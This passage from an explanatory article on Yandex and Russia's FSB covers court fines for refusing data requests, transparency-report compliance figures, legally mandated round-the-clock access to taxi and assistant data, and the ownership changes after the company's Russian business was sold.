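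A Moscow court also fined Yandex 2 million roubles in June 2023 for refusing to share user information with the FSB. Two years later, a fine over its assistant Alisa was only 10,000 roubles (€107), according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian tech giant fined for refusing to grant FSB round-the-clock access* (2025). The FSB had wanted constant remote access to Alisa, which had more than 64 million users, and to the smart home system it controls. The Moscow Times' *FSB Seeks 24/7 Access to Yandex Smart Home System* (2025) reports that the same court had previously fined Yandex similar amounts for withholding geolocation data and private chats.

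Sources told Vedomosti that the reason for these refusals was financial, as the fines cost far less than the equipment needed to meet the FSB's demands. Yandex has not commented on the cases. Cost and a wish to protect users may both have played a part, but if cost was the main reason, the state could end the resistance by raising the fines.

### Requests and constant access

Yandex refuses few of the ordinary requests it gets from police, courts and other agencies. The table combines half-yearly figures from Yandex's *Transparency Report* with annual figures from McCrea and The New Times' *«Yandex» in 2024 satisfied almost 60 thousand requests from authorities* (2025).

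| Period | Requests for user data | Share met | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not given | about 84% | McCrea |
| 2023 | 68,969 | 79% | The New Times |
| 2024 | 77,979 | 74% | The New Times |
| July to December 2025 | 74,227 | 87% | Yandex |

In the second half of 2025 Yandex fulfilled 64,268 requests, more than the 57,434 it fulfilled in all of 2024. About 69% of the requests in that half-year concerned taxis and other transport, and 18% food delivery. Both services record where a person was and when, much as the city's cameras do. Email accounted for only 6%. Yandex says it hands over the contents of emails and messages only on a court order, and that Russian law forbids it from telling users about a request.

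Yandex's high rate of compliance doesn't prove abuse, since many requests may concern thefts, missing people or fraud. Yandex says it checks each request and gives only what it requires. It also says refusing a valid request can lead to a penalty, the suspension of its business or criminal liability for its chief executive. This is close to Bakunov's account of how the state applies pressure.

More importantly, Yandex's figures exclude disclosures under Article 10.1 of Russia's information law. Among other duties, the article requires companies on a state register of "organisers of information distribution" to give the security services access to user data. So the published percentages can't show how much data the FSB gets this way, and with constant access the FSB doesn't need to send requests.

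Taxi data is the clearest case. *User X with driver Y traveled from point A to point B* (Konttinen, Reiter and Dmitriev, 2023) describes an order by the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, that gave the FSB round-the-clock access, from 1 September 2023, to data from taxi services on a register. Yandex's was the only service on the register. Until then, an agency had to make a formal request, which the company could refuse. According to internal messages, Yandex stored all the data in Russia, with no "material or logical division" between Russian and foreign users. The service was operating in more than 20 countries, including Norway, Finland and Israel, when customers abroad began asking where their data went.

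### New owners

The state had influence over Yandex's ownership before it had this kind of access. In 2019 the company gave a "golden share" to the Public Interest Foundation, which had links to the Kremlin. According to McCrea, the foundation could veto important decisions, block a takeover and temporarily remove the management. One of the Kremlin's stated worries was that foreigners might obtain Russians' data.

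After the invasion, Yandex's Dutch parent company decided to leave Russia. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022), citing The Bell, reported that in November 2022 Alexei Kudrin, then head of Russia's state audit office, agreed with Vladimir Putin on a plan to divide the company's assets. Kudrin was to lead a new management structure and receive about 5% of the parent company. In July 2024 the Dutch parent completed the sale of the Russian business to a group of Russian investors for 475 billion roubles.

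Yandex continued to refuse some requests after the sale removed its foreign parent, which had been subject to European law and accountable to shareholders abroad. The FSB complained about Alisa in May 2025, ten months after the deal closed. Yandex met a larger share of ordinary requests in late 2025 than in 2024, but this may be due as much to better-prepared requests or a different mix of requests as to the new owners.

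Those owners have kept changing. A businessman, Alexander Kalin, acquired 6.8% of the shares in the summer of 2025 and has since sold them, according to CNews's *Новый акционер «Яндекса» не продержался и двух лет* (2026). CNews also reported that the technology entrepreneur Alexander Chachava left the board in November 2026 as the European Union announced sanctions on him.

The FSB's access is spreading beyond technology companies. The Russian service of The Moscow Times reported in October 2026 that the electricity supplier Mosenergosbyt plans to add 31 items to the customer data it sends the FSB, including password changes and failed attempts to pay a bill. From March 2027 the FSB will also have round-the-clock access to the personal data of cryptocurrency exchange customers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s FSB gets round-the-clock access to crypto exchange customer data* (2026). Banks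 and other firms had proposed that the FSB get data only on request.
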